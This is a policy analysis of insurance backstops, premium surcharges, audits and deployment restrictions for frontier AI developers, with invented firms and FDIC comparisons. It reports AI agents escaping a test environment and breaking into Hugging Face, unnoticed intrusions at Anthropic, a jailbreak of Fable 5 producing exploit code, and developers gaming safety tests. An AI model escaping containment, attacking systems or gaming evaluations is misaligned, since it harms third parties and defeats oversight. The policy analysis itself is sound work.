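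CSIS does not name one either. It wants Congress to define in advance what kind of AI failure would release federal money, how large the losses must be and who would certify the event. As a warning, it cites a dispute over about $1.4 billion between the drug company Merck and its insurers, which arose from a 2017 cyberattack and was not settled until January 2024. A vague definition of a breach could cause similar delays. Larkfield's lawyers might argue for years about whether its release was a "major new version" that needed a test.

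Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) would leave more of the discipline to the industry. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, they propose a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool money for safety research. Insurers can usually raise a customer's price or demand repairs before they refuse to renew a policy, so a mutual would be well placed to apply graduated sanctions. But its members would be judging a competitor. They might treat Larkfield leniently because they expected the same treatment later, or expel it to win its customers. If the mutual were the only source of cover, expulsion would do much the same damage as exclusion from a backstop.

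Another proposal would make all the leading developers pay part of the damage when one of them causes a catastrophe it cannot afford. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give them a reason to monitor one another and perhaps to insure one another, as many large American law firms do. Larkfield's rivals, who would pay $10 billion through the pool if its model caused a disaster, would want to know about the missing test, but they would still need a right to ask about it.

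In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, comes closer to a sequence of penalties. He would require developers to buy private liability insurance. Insurers would charge more for a model whose risks they could not judge, and could make continued cover conditional on the developer fixing faults. However, he intends this for losses that private insurers can afford. He suggests public backstops and shared liability for larger losses, but does not explain how the government should treat a developer that breaks the conditions.

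Carpenter and colleagues propose a more modest first step, a yearly exercise in which the government describes an imaginary AI disaster and insurers estimate the losses. The terrorism insurance programme already runs a similar exercise, and the whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version could help the government decide how large each layer of cover should be, but it would not impose conditions on developers or reveal who was breaking them.

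Several of these authors, or their sponsors, would benefit from what they recommend. AIUC sells AI insurance and employs Trout, Kvist and Dattani, although Trout wrote his 2024 plan as an independent researcher. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes having licensed private organizations check AI systems, sponsored the CSIS report, which recommends the same approach. AIUC's July report has 37 authors, including Bri Treece of Fathom, Weil, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, but they do make agreement between CSIS and AIUC weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

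### The politics of AI liability

Developers have little reason to want liability cover if they doubt that courts will hold them liable. In October 2026 the Trump administration favoured liability over new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Legal experts were less sure that existing law was strong enough, and few precedents settle whether a model's developer or its user should pay.

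On October 9 the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had recently created, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not specify a penalty.

About five weeks later the task force changed its approach. An unnamed official said the task force had advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, because the threat of punishment could discourage companies from sharing information (Eastland (2026), *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The advice appears to concern action by regulators, not lawsuits by victims. There is a good case for protecting companies that report promptly, but the October warning was easy to abandon because it did not commit the government to any specific action.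 A rule that set a penalty for late reports and a credit for prompt ones would have been harder to drop.

The administration and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia have also signed an accord that endorses outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could make outside checks on AI developers compulsory. Weil reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Members would have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse at the end of a Congress. Weil thinks a simple amendment could connect its checks to compulsory insurance. A federal backstop would be a larger step. CSIS wants Congress to collect data on AI incidents before it commits public money.

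The discussion draft that preceded the bill, the Great American AI Act, included fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Larkfield had broken such a law for 80 days, it could have owed $80 million. That would pay for a great deal of testing, but it is only 1.6 percent of the company's $5 billion in assets and might be much less than the company would gain by beating a rival to market.

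### Five possible triggers

A fine or surcharge needs a trigger, and there is little agreement on how to measure AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for national AI rules in June and found that it described how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the rules would depend on.

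The table compares the most likely triggers for a backstop. It lists missed tests and failed tests separately because a developer would evade them in different ways.

| Trigger | Who could measure it | How early it moves | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed safety test | An official who compares release dates with test certificates | On the day of release | Call a new version a minor update, or use it only inside the company |
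| Failed safety test | An independent or government laboratory | Before release | Train the model to pass, or submit a safer version than the one it sells |
| Security lapse | The developer, an inspector or a victim | Before an attack if somebody checks the defences, otherwise afterwards | Avoid looking for intrusions |
| Late incident report | An official who compares two dates | After one incident, but perhaps before a worse one | Delay the moment when it officially "discovers" the incident |
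| Audit finding | A licensed verifier or an insurer | Possibly months before any harm | Hire a lenient auditor or limit what the auditor sees |

A missed test is the closest equivalent to a capital ratio, because it is a fact that both sides can check. But the incidents of summer 2026 show how much could go undetected if regulators relied on missed tests. In July, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and had reduced some of their safeguards. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other company. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an outside investigation that found about 700 agents took part in the attack.

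MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that in such incidents the companies had not yet released the models. A duty to test before release would therefore not have caught the problem. OpenAI was running a test when the agents escaped, so an official who asked only whether it tested its models would have found nothing wrong. A backstop would need conditions on how developers run their tests and how they use models inside the company.

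A failed test gives more information than a missed one, but it requires a definition of failure. A model that cannot complete a cyberattack in the laboratory may complete one later with better instructions or software. Developers who know a test's questions could also prepare a model for them. The government could make this harder by using classified tests. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government share summary scores from its national security tests with insurers, which could use them to set prices. A backstop could use the same scores as a trigger, but the developer would struggle to challenge a penalty based on questions it was not allowed to see.

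Developers can miss their own security lapses. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its test runs and found three intrusions it had not noticed. Its staff had left the test environments unsealed "due to a misunderstanding". An inspector who checked the network connections could have found the fault before any intrusion, so the open connection would be a better trigger for sanctions than the attack.

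Counting incidents would be less useful. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their experiments went wrong. If each case added to a penalty, the developer that searched its records most carefully would pay the most.

Late reporting has a similar problem. Illinois now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If a backstop started its own 72-hour clock when the developer learned of an incident, a developer that never checked its records would not be counted as late. The backstop's conditions could require regular reviews of test records, so that skipping a review was also a breach.

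Even then, developers might describe a serious incident as a minor one. Aviation regulators encourage candour by giving pilots who report near misses some protection from enforcement. NASA has run the reporting system since 1976, and removes identifying details from the tens of thousands of reports it receives each year. CSIS recommends a similar voluntary system for routine AI incidents and compulsory reports for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. A backstop could give similar protection to developers who report accidental breaches.

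An audit can find faults that nobody thought to list in the conditions. Its value depends on the auditor's judgment and on who hires the auditor.

### Who should hire the auditor

Connecticut will be the first state to test licensed verifiers. Under a law that the governor signed in June 2026, the state may license up to five verifiers in a pilot that starts in July 2027. The state will decide which harms to prevent, and the verifiers will write the technical criteria and check whether particular uses of AI meet them. Companies can choose whether to take part, and those that pass can use the result as evidence in their defence if they are sued. Withdrawing that benefit would be a mild penalty, similar to FEMA's decision to end Fort Myers Beach's insurance discount while leaving its cover in place.

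Other states have done less to control who performs the audits. CSIS notes that Illinois and New York require frontier developers to get outside audits but do not license the auditors or set standards for their independence. The federal discussion draft could have overridden those requirements for three years.

Weil objects that even licensed verifiers would depend on the developers that choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and could switch to a more generous agency. If five verifiers shared ten developers equally, each verifier would have two clients and would risk losing half its income by giving one of them a failing assessment. The government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but Weil argues that it would need expertise to recognise leniency, and private verifiers were proposed mainly because the government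 lacks expertise.

CSIS replies that rating agencies had no effective supervisor, whereas verifiers would hold a public license. It adds that Connecticut's law and a similar bill in Ohio ban verifiers' staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. These rules address some conflicts of interest, but a verifier would still want to keep its client. A backstop authority could largely remove that incentive by assigning a verifier to each developer and paying it from premiums.

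Weil would rather give the job to insurers, because an insurer that overlooks a fault has to pay the claims. AIUC already works partly this way. It insures companies that meet its own safety standard, and outside evaluators test their systems every quarter. But as Weil acknowledges, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in a disaster too large for it to cover. The same limit applies to Larkfield's industry pool, which would lose $10 billion whether the disaster cost $11 billion or $50 billion. The government would pay for everything above $10 billion, so it has the strongest reason to choose the auditor itself.

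### METR's review of Anthropic

An auditor also needs access to the developer's records. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to test how much developers will show an outsider. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR could also publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a February risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey.

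METR then studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work resembled what a backstop's auditor would do, although METR was not checking compliance with a safety duty, and faster research would not by itself breach a condition of cover. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people, and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. A similar review of ten developers every year would need only five or six full-time staff, so cost should not be a serious obstacle.

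The result was much less precise than a capital ratio. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it. The main benchmark gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a penalty applied at 2 times, that estimate would put the company just below the threshold, but much of the interval would lie above it.

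Developers can present such uncertainty in their own favour. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet accelerated its research "by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Bankers can likewise choose favourable estimates for doubtful loans. Automatic penalties would therefore work better if they depended on dates and yes-or-no facts, such as whether Larkfield had a test certificate. Officials could use estimates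 like METR's to decide where to look more closely.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions but omits a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed this evidence because, it said, the information could help other developers progress faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether the report's findings depended on them. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

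Britain's House of Commons has had less access than METR. Liam Byrne, who chairs its business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. On December 4, he asked again for a confidential copy and gave the company a week to provide it (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

The authority running a backstop could penalise a developer without publishing its secrets, as bank supervisors do when they act on confidential examination reports. But if only the developer and the authority saw the evidence, nobody else could tell whether the authority had been too lenient. Congress learned how supervisors had treated Silicon Valley Bank because GAO could inspect their records and report on them. An AI backstop would need an independent auditor with similar rights.

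Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, but Larkfield would have little reason to do the same if an auditor's findings could cost it money. The federal discussion draft would have required developers to give verifiers prompt access to unredacted material, with protection for trade secrets. A backstop could make the same access a condition of cover and treat refusal as a breach. An official could establish that breach without knowing what the developer had withheld.

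## Premium surcharges and higher retentions for an AI developer

A government with proof of a breach could penalise the developer without restricting its products, by charging more for the cover or making the developer pay more of any loss itself. These penalties should be easier for officials to impose than any limit on what a developer may sell, but they deter a breach only if they cost the developer more than it expects to gain from the breach.

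### A hypothetical breach at a large developer

Brackwell is an invented AI developer with revenue of $50 billion a year. Anthropic, a real developer, was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

In this example, the government covers $20 billion of losses above a retention of $500 million, and there is no industry pool. Each year there is a 0.5 percent chance of a disaster that uses up all the cover and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no chance of a smaller claim. The government should expect to pay 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million a year on average, and it charges Brackwell that amount as a premium.

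Brackwell skips a required test, and the government triples its premium for a year. The extra $200 million is about a day and a half of Brackwell's revenue.

Suppose the government instead raises the retention to $5 billion and leaves the top of the cover where it was. Brackwell would pay another $4.5 billion in a disaster, but with a 0.5 percent chance of one each year, the expected cost is only $22.5 million a year, or four hours of revenue. The government would also have to avoid lowering the premium, because its own expected cost falls by the same amount, and a premium based strictly on risk would fall too and cancel the penalty.

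Both amounts grow with the chance of a disaster. The table gives them in millions of dollars.

| Yearly chance of a total loss, % | Normal premium | Added by tripling the premium | Added by a $5 billion retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 90 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 225 |

Brackwell will compare these costs with what it gains by releasing its model early. The next table treats all the extra revenue as profit, which overstates the gain. As in the earlier deterrence example, the government discovers half of all breaches and penalises 90 percent of those, so Brackwell faces a 45 percent chance of a penalty. The last column instead assumes that the government raises the retention for one year after every breach.

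| Extra revenue from the early release | Gain, $ million | Surcharge needed, $ million | Chance of a total loss at which the higher retention would deter the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent for one month | 208 | 463 | 4.6 percent |
| 10 percent for three months | 1,250 | 2,778 | 28 percent |
| 20 percent for a year | 10,000 | 22,222 | None |

Tripling the premium would not deter even the smallest of these breaches. If the costs of serving extra customers halved the gain from that breach to $104 million, a certain surcharge of $200 million would deter it, but a 45 percent chance of that surcharge would not, because its expected cost would be only $90 million. The higher retention is a weaker deterrent, since it can never cost Brackwell more than $4.5 billion and so could not deter the largest breach even if a disaster were certain.

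The surcharge is small because the government based the premium on the expected loss, and the disaster is unlikely. Suppose the missing test doubled the chance of a disaster to 1 percent. The government's expected cost would rise by $100 million, so a $200 million surcharge is already twice the cost of the added risk. To offset a gain of $1.25 billion with a penalty Brackwell was certain to pay, the government would have to charge 2.5 percent of the company's annual revenue, which would be a fine rather than a price for cover.

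A surcharge set as a multiple of the premium is also a larger burden for smaller companies. For a developer with $1 billion in revenue and the same cover, $200 million would be 73 days of revenue. The government could keep Brackwell's surcharge in place for five years, for a total of $1 billion. But if it kept charging after Brackwell had run the test, it would repeat the fault of the full-year flood surcharge.

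A higher retention has one advantage over a surcharge, because it makes the next breach more expensive. If skipping another test added half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, Brackwell's own expected loss would rise by $25 million instead of $2.5 million. Its managers might also fear a $4.5 billion loss more than its expected cost suggests, particularly if lenders asked about it.

All of this assumes that courts would hold Brackwell liable. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless liability law supports it. If courts blamed Brackwell's customers for half of all disasters, the expected cost of the higher retention would fall to about $11 million a year.

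### When the developer cannot pay its retention

Larkfield, the smaller invented developer, has $5 billion that a court could reach, just enough to cover a $5 billion retention. But a disaster would drive away customers and investors, so Larkfield might have much less by the time the courts decided what it owed. The table shows, in billions of dollars, who would bear a $20.5 billion loss if Larkfield had only $1.5 billion left.

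| | Retention of $500 million | Retention of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Government | 20 | 15.5 |
| Victims, without compensation | 0 | 3.5 |

The higher retention costs Larkfield another $1 billion and its victims $3.5 billion. As with exclusion, most of the penalty falls on people who had nothing to do with the breach. Raising the retention further would increase only the victims' losses.

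The government could protect the victims by paying them in full and billing Larkfield for the retention afterwards. It would recover $1.5 billion and lose the other $3.5 billion, because Larkfield would still be judgment-proof for most of its retention.

Collateral would deal with both problems. Larkfield would place money with a trustee before any accident, and the trustee would release it to victims if one occurred. This would also make the penalty much heavier. If a company could earn 10 percent a year by investing in its own business and the collateral earned 4 percent in government bonds, setting aside $4.5 billion would cost it $270 million a year, twelve times the expected cost of the higher retention. Brackwell could probably manage this, but the deposit would take nine-tenths of Larkfield's assets and might force it to close. For a weaker developer, the government would have to raise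 the retention in much smaller steps.

Economists disagree about whether a judgment-proof firm, which could not pay for the harm it causes, should be made to hold assets or buy insurance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout reviews the research and reports that holding assets may work better if the firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance if it mainly controls how bad the accident is. Testing a model before release mostly affects the likelihood, which favours holding assets, while a system for quickly shutting down a dangerous model would limit the damage, which favours insurance. Trout also cites a 2019 study of oil drilling by Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve the conduct of judgment-proof firms.

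### A catastrophe bond that costs more for unsafe developers

Outside investors could supply the collateral. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, January 2026) proposed catastrophe bonds for AI, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly charge called a coupon. If a disaster defined in the contract occurs, some or all of the money pays for the damage and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise, they eventually get all of it back.

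The coupon would have a base rate and a surcharge that depended on the developer's safety practices. An independent body would measure those practices with a Catastrophic Risk Index, which does not exist yet. Reti and Weil expect the index to draw on the work of organisations such as METR. Developers would have to accept outside audits and publish measures of their risk.

The bonds' coupon is estimated as the expected yearly loss plus a multiple of that loss. The estimate assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would demand a multiple of 4 to 6, because the risk is new and hard to model. The coupon would then be between 10 percent (2 + 4 × 2) and 14 percent (2 + 6 × 2) of the money invested. If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could raise between $350 million and $500 million.

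At that size the safety surcharge would be tiny. If a poor score moved a developer with $100 million of bonds from the bottom of the price range to the top, its coupon would rise from $10 million to $14 million. Brackwell earns that extra $4 million in less than an hour. The whole market would at first raise no more than $500 million, the amount of Brackwell's original retention. Reti and Weil think it could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if governments made the bonds compulsory.

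The bonds would be more useful as a source of money that a bankrupt developer could not spend. They could also pay quickly. Reti and Weil suggest that a measurable technical failure could trigger payment into escrow, where the money would stay until a court confirmed who was liable.

Judging by their prices, a backstop priced at expected cost would also be generous. With a 0.5 percent chance of a total loss and the same multiples, investors would want between 2.5 and 3.5 percent a year, or $500 million to $700 million for Brackwell's $20 billion of cover. Even after the government tripled the premium to $300 million, Brackwell would pay far less than investors would charge, if they would take on that much risk at all.

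### Deposit insurance premiums since 1991

The United States has charged riskier banks more for deposit insurance since 1993. For almost 60 years before that, every bank paid the same basic rate. The 1991 law that created prompt corrective action also required premiums based on risk, and the FDIC sorted banks into nine groups by capital category and examination rating. The table compares the safest group with the riskiest, using figures from Garnett, Henry and colleagues' *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (2020). Premiums are in cents per $100 of deposits.

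| | Safest group | Riskiest group |
|---|---|---|
| Premium, 1993 to 1995 | 23 | 31 |
| Premium, late 1996 to 2006 | 0 | 27 |
| Premium, 2007 to 2008 | 5 to 7 | 43 |
| Banks that failed within five years | 0.77% | 28.84% |

The riskiest banks were 37 times as likely to fail as the safest, but at first their premiums were only a third higher, a difference of $800,000 a year on $1 billion of deposits. These failure rates come from applying the same criteria to banks as far back as 1985. They show that the FDIC ranked the groups correctly, but not that the premiums made banks more careful.

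The FDIC kept the range so narrow partly because it needed to rebuild its fund after the failures of the 1980s, and most of the money had to come from the safest group, which included most banks. It also feared that a high premium would push a weak bank into failure. A private insurer could drop such a customer, but the FDIC was the only deposit insurer and would have had to pay for the failure. The government would have the same worry about Larkfield but hardly any about Brackwell, which could easily pay a large surcharge.

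There was also pressure to lower premiums whenever the fund looked healthy. In 1950, after banks complained about the cost, the FDIC began refunding part of their premiums, and it stopped only when failures mounted in the 1980s. In 1995 it cut the charge for the highest-rated banks to the legal minimum of $2,000 a year. According to the FDIC's announcement, its chairman said the cut recognised how much these banks had already paid and did not mean they posed "near-zero risk".

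In 1996 Congress went further and barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks anything while the fund held at least 1.25 percent of insured deposits. For roughly ten years, about 95 percent of banks paid nothing. Rapidly growing banks and new ones gained most. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks, with $262 billion in deposits, had never paid a premium. Shaffer, in *Deposit Insurance Pricing*, thought the high premiums of the early 1990s were an overreaction to past losses and cutting them almost to zero was another overreaction.

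Congress let the FDIC charge every bank again from 2007 but gave older banks $4.7 billion in credits for what they had paid in the 1990s, so the fund hardly grew before the financial crisis. At the end of 2007 it equaled 1.22 percent of insured deposits, but the FDIC later calculated that it would have needed more than 2 percent to avoid running out during the crisis. Banks had paid nothing in good years, and by 2009, in the middle of a recession, the FDIC had to raise every bank's rate, impose a special charge of $5.5 billion and collect $45.7 billion of future premiums early, according to its history of the crisis.

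Pressure to cut premiums has returned. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed large reductions, again citing the health of the fund (Sanneh (2026), *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*).

An AI backstop would be even more vulnerable to this pressure, because its fund could look healthy for decades. If the chance of a total loss is 0.5 percent each year, there is a 90 percent chance that 20 years will pass without one. After 20 such years, Brackwell would have paid $2 billion in premiums and claimed nothing. It would have a persuasive case for lower premiums, even though one disaster would cost the government ten times what Brackwell had paid.

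The banking record is more encouraging about surcharges than about ordinary premiums. Congress relieved 95 percent of banks of premiums but left the charges on the weak minority in place. The riskiest banks still paid 27 cents, and the gap between them and the banks that paid nothing was wider than before. A surcharge on one developer that had broken a rule might also survive if the law kept it separate from the ordinary premium and the size of the fund. But a developer as large as Brackwell would have far more influence in Congress than a failing bank.

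### Whether insurance prices make firms safer

Cyber insurance is the closest private precedent. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to discuss how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would work out which security measures prevented attacks and offer discounts to firms that adopted them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that it did little to improve security. They doubt that insurers will make AI safer, and they base their case on this record.

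Most insurers set their prices by a company's revenue and industry. They judged its security by long questionnaires, which could establish that a firm encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. A firm that spent more on security usually paid the same premium, so premiums gave firms no reason to spend more. Insurers that asked for a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor that did not.

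Insurers also had little data, because most victims did not have to report attacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) explains that an unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Those increases were as large as Brackwell's, but insurers made them in response to losses across the market, not to penalize carelessness. Some insurers also supplied lawyers who discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, in case the record was later used against the customer in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI and would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports.

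Trout replies that cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and broadly agree on which protections to require, such as two-factor authentication. He also argues that even a crude premium, based only on a company's size and activity, discourages firms from taking too much risk, since they pay more as they expand. Brackwell's figures don't support this, at least for rare disasters. Its normal premium is 0.2 percent of its revenue, too little to slow its growth. If the yearly chance of a total loss were 5 percent, the premium would be 2 percent of revenue and the argument would be stronger.

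Trout's best evidence on pricing comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. He says the insurers turned out to be roughly right. So insurers can sometimes judge a rare risk with little data, although this does not show that their prices made the reactors safer.

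Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance is likely to reduce harm, despite moral hazard, if a firm would otherwise have weak reasons to be careful and the insurer can observe its precautions and adjust the premium to match. A firm may have weak reasons to be careful because it is judgment-proof, racing its rivals or run by overconfident founders. He expects the largest benefit for catastrophes that harm outsiders. A company loses fewer sales when its model escapes during a test and attacks strangers than when its product injures customers, who may stop buying it.

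For advanced AI, he recommends compulsory catastrophe-only insurance from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, as some large technology companies do for other risks, because the subsidiary would depend too much on the developer to restrain it. He also favours liability without proof of fault, so that insurers work on preventing accidents instead of arguing over blame. Few of these conditions exist today. Many ordinary insurers are excluding AI risk from their policies, and CSIS cites a report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80 percent of requests to do so.

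A public backstop that every leading developer had to join would remove one of the obstacles that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, because the authority could inspect developers thoroughly without losing customers to a less strict competitor. A fixed surcharge for a missed test would also avoid the hardest part of pricing, which is estimating the risk. But the surcharge would make AI safer only if the test was worth running, and cyber insurers spent years requiring protections without good evidence about which worked.

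## Deployment restrictions and mandatory remediation for an AI developer

Tripling the premium for Brackwell, the larger invented AI developer, would cost it only about a day and a half of revenue. A deployment restriction would instead reduce its sales, so the penalty would be greatest when the developer had the most to gain from releasing a model quickly. The government could pair the restriction with a binding remediation plan. But restrictions also affect customers, and officials need stronger legal powers to impose them than to raise premiums.

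### Four restrictions, from mild to severe

The table sets four possible restrictions beside the nearest limits on a weak bank.

| Restriction | What the developer may still do | Nearest limit on a bank |
|---|---|---|
| No new high-risk uses | Sell the model for everything customers already use it for | An undercapitalized bank needs approval to enter a new line of business |
| No new customers | Serve its existing customers | An undercapitalized bank may not grow until its supervisor accepts a plan |
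| No release of the next model | Sell its current models to anyone | A critically undercapitalized bank needs permission for major transactions outside its ordinary business |
| Withdrawal of the current model | Sell older models | A supervisor can make a significantly undercapitalized bank give up a risky activity |

The limit on a bank's growth is tighter than a ban on an AI developer taking new customers, because it covers growth in total assets from any source. Under the ban, the developer's existing customers could still double their use of a model. To copy the banking rule, the government would have to cap the computing power the developer uses to serve the model.

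How restrictions rank in severity can depend on the developer's plans. A one-month ban on releasing its next model would hardly affect a company that is a year from launch, while a company about to launch might rather turn away new customers than delay the release.

The restrictions also serve different purposes. Suppose Larkfield, the smaller invented developer, has released a model without the required safety test. The first two restrictions stop the public's exposure from growing, and the third stops Larkfield from repeating the breach with another model. Only withdrawal removes the untested model from the hospitals and banks that use it. None of the four restrictions covers a developer's internal use of a model, which is how the Hugging Face attack began.

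### What a one-month delay would cost

Suppose Brackwell's next model would add 10 percent to its revenue of $50 billion a year. A one-month delay would cost it about $417 million in sales, roughly twice the $200 million surcharge from tripling its premium. If half of that would have gone to serving the extra customers, the lost profit would be about $208 million. The loss could be larger, because some customers might move to a rival and stay there. Losing 1 percent of existing revenue for a year would cost Brackwell another $500 million.

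Rivals would pick up some of the sales Brackwell lost. Brackwell's customers would lose whatever the new model could do that other models could not, and its suppliers of chips and computing power might lose orders. But accident victims would keep the protection that exclusion from the backstop would take away.

A delay also suits a breach that mainly saves the developer time. If Brackwell gained three months by skipping a test, holding back an equally valuable model for three months would take away roughly what it gained. The next table uses the three breaches from the surcharge example and assumes that the delayed model would have added 10 percent to revenue.

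| Extra revenue from the early release | Gain, $ million | Delay needed if the penalty is certain | Delay needed at a 45 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent for one month | 208 | Half a month | 1.1 months |
| 10 percent for three months | 1,250 | 3 months | 6.7 months |
| 20 percent for a year | 10,000 | 24 months | 53 months |

The 45 percent chance comes from the surcharge example, but a missed release test should be easier to discover than most breaches. At a 90 percent chance, a delay of 3.3 months would deter the middle breach. No plausible delay would deter the largest breach. A developer that could not release a model for two years would probably no longer be a leading developer, and officials would be as reluctant to order such a delay as to exclude the developer.

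### Powers in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission explicit power over general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to many tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, a page with the text of the law, the Commission may ask a provider to take three kinds of measure:

- to comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and representation in the EU
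- to reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU
- to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. A provider that fails to take a requested measure can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Brackwell, 3 percent would be $1.5 billion, about what a delay of three and a half months would cost it.

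The duty to test the most capable models is in Article 55, which the first kind of measure does not mention. If Larkfield skipped a test in Europe, the Commission could fine it, but would have to use the second or third kind of measure to change how Larkfield sold the model.

Before asking for a measure, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. Binding commitments come close to a remediation plan, but Article 93 sets no deadline for the dialogue and never requires the Commission to move to a harsher measure, so it leaves as much to officials' judgment as section 39 of the American banking law does.

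American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of Brackwell's revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely mainly on transparency, incident reports and audits rather than a power to suspend a model.

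### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already used a power meant for controlling exports to force a leading model off the market. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. On June 9, the company released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

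Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone, which made the order the harshest of the four restrictions.

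On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier pre-release access to its most capable models.

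The suspension therefore led to a specific repair, which outsiders tested, in less than three weeks. It is less clear whether the suspension made anyone safer. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company has an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, an attacker could have used another model while Fable 5 was unavailable.

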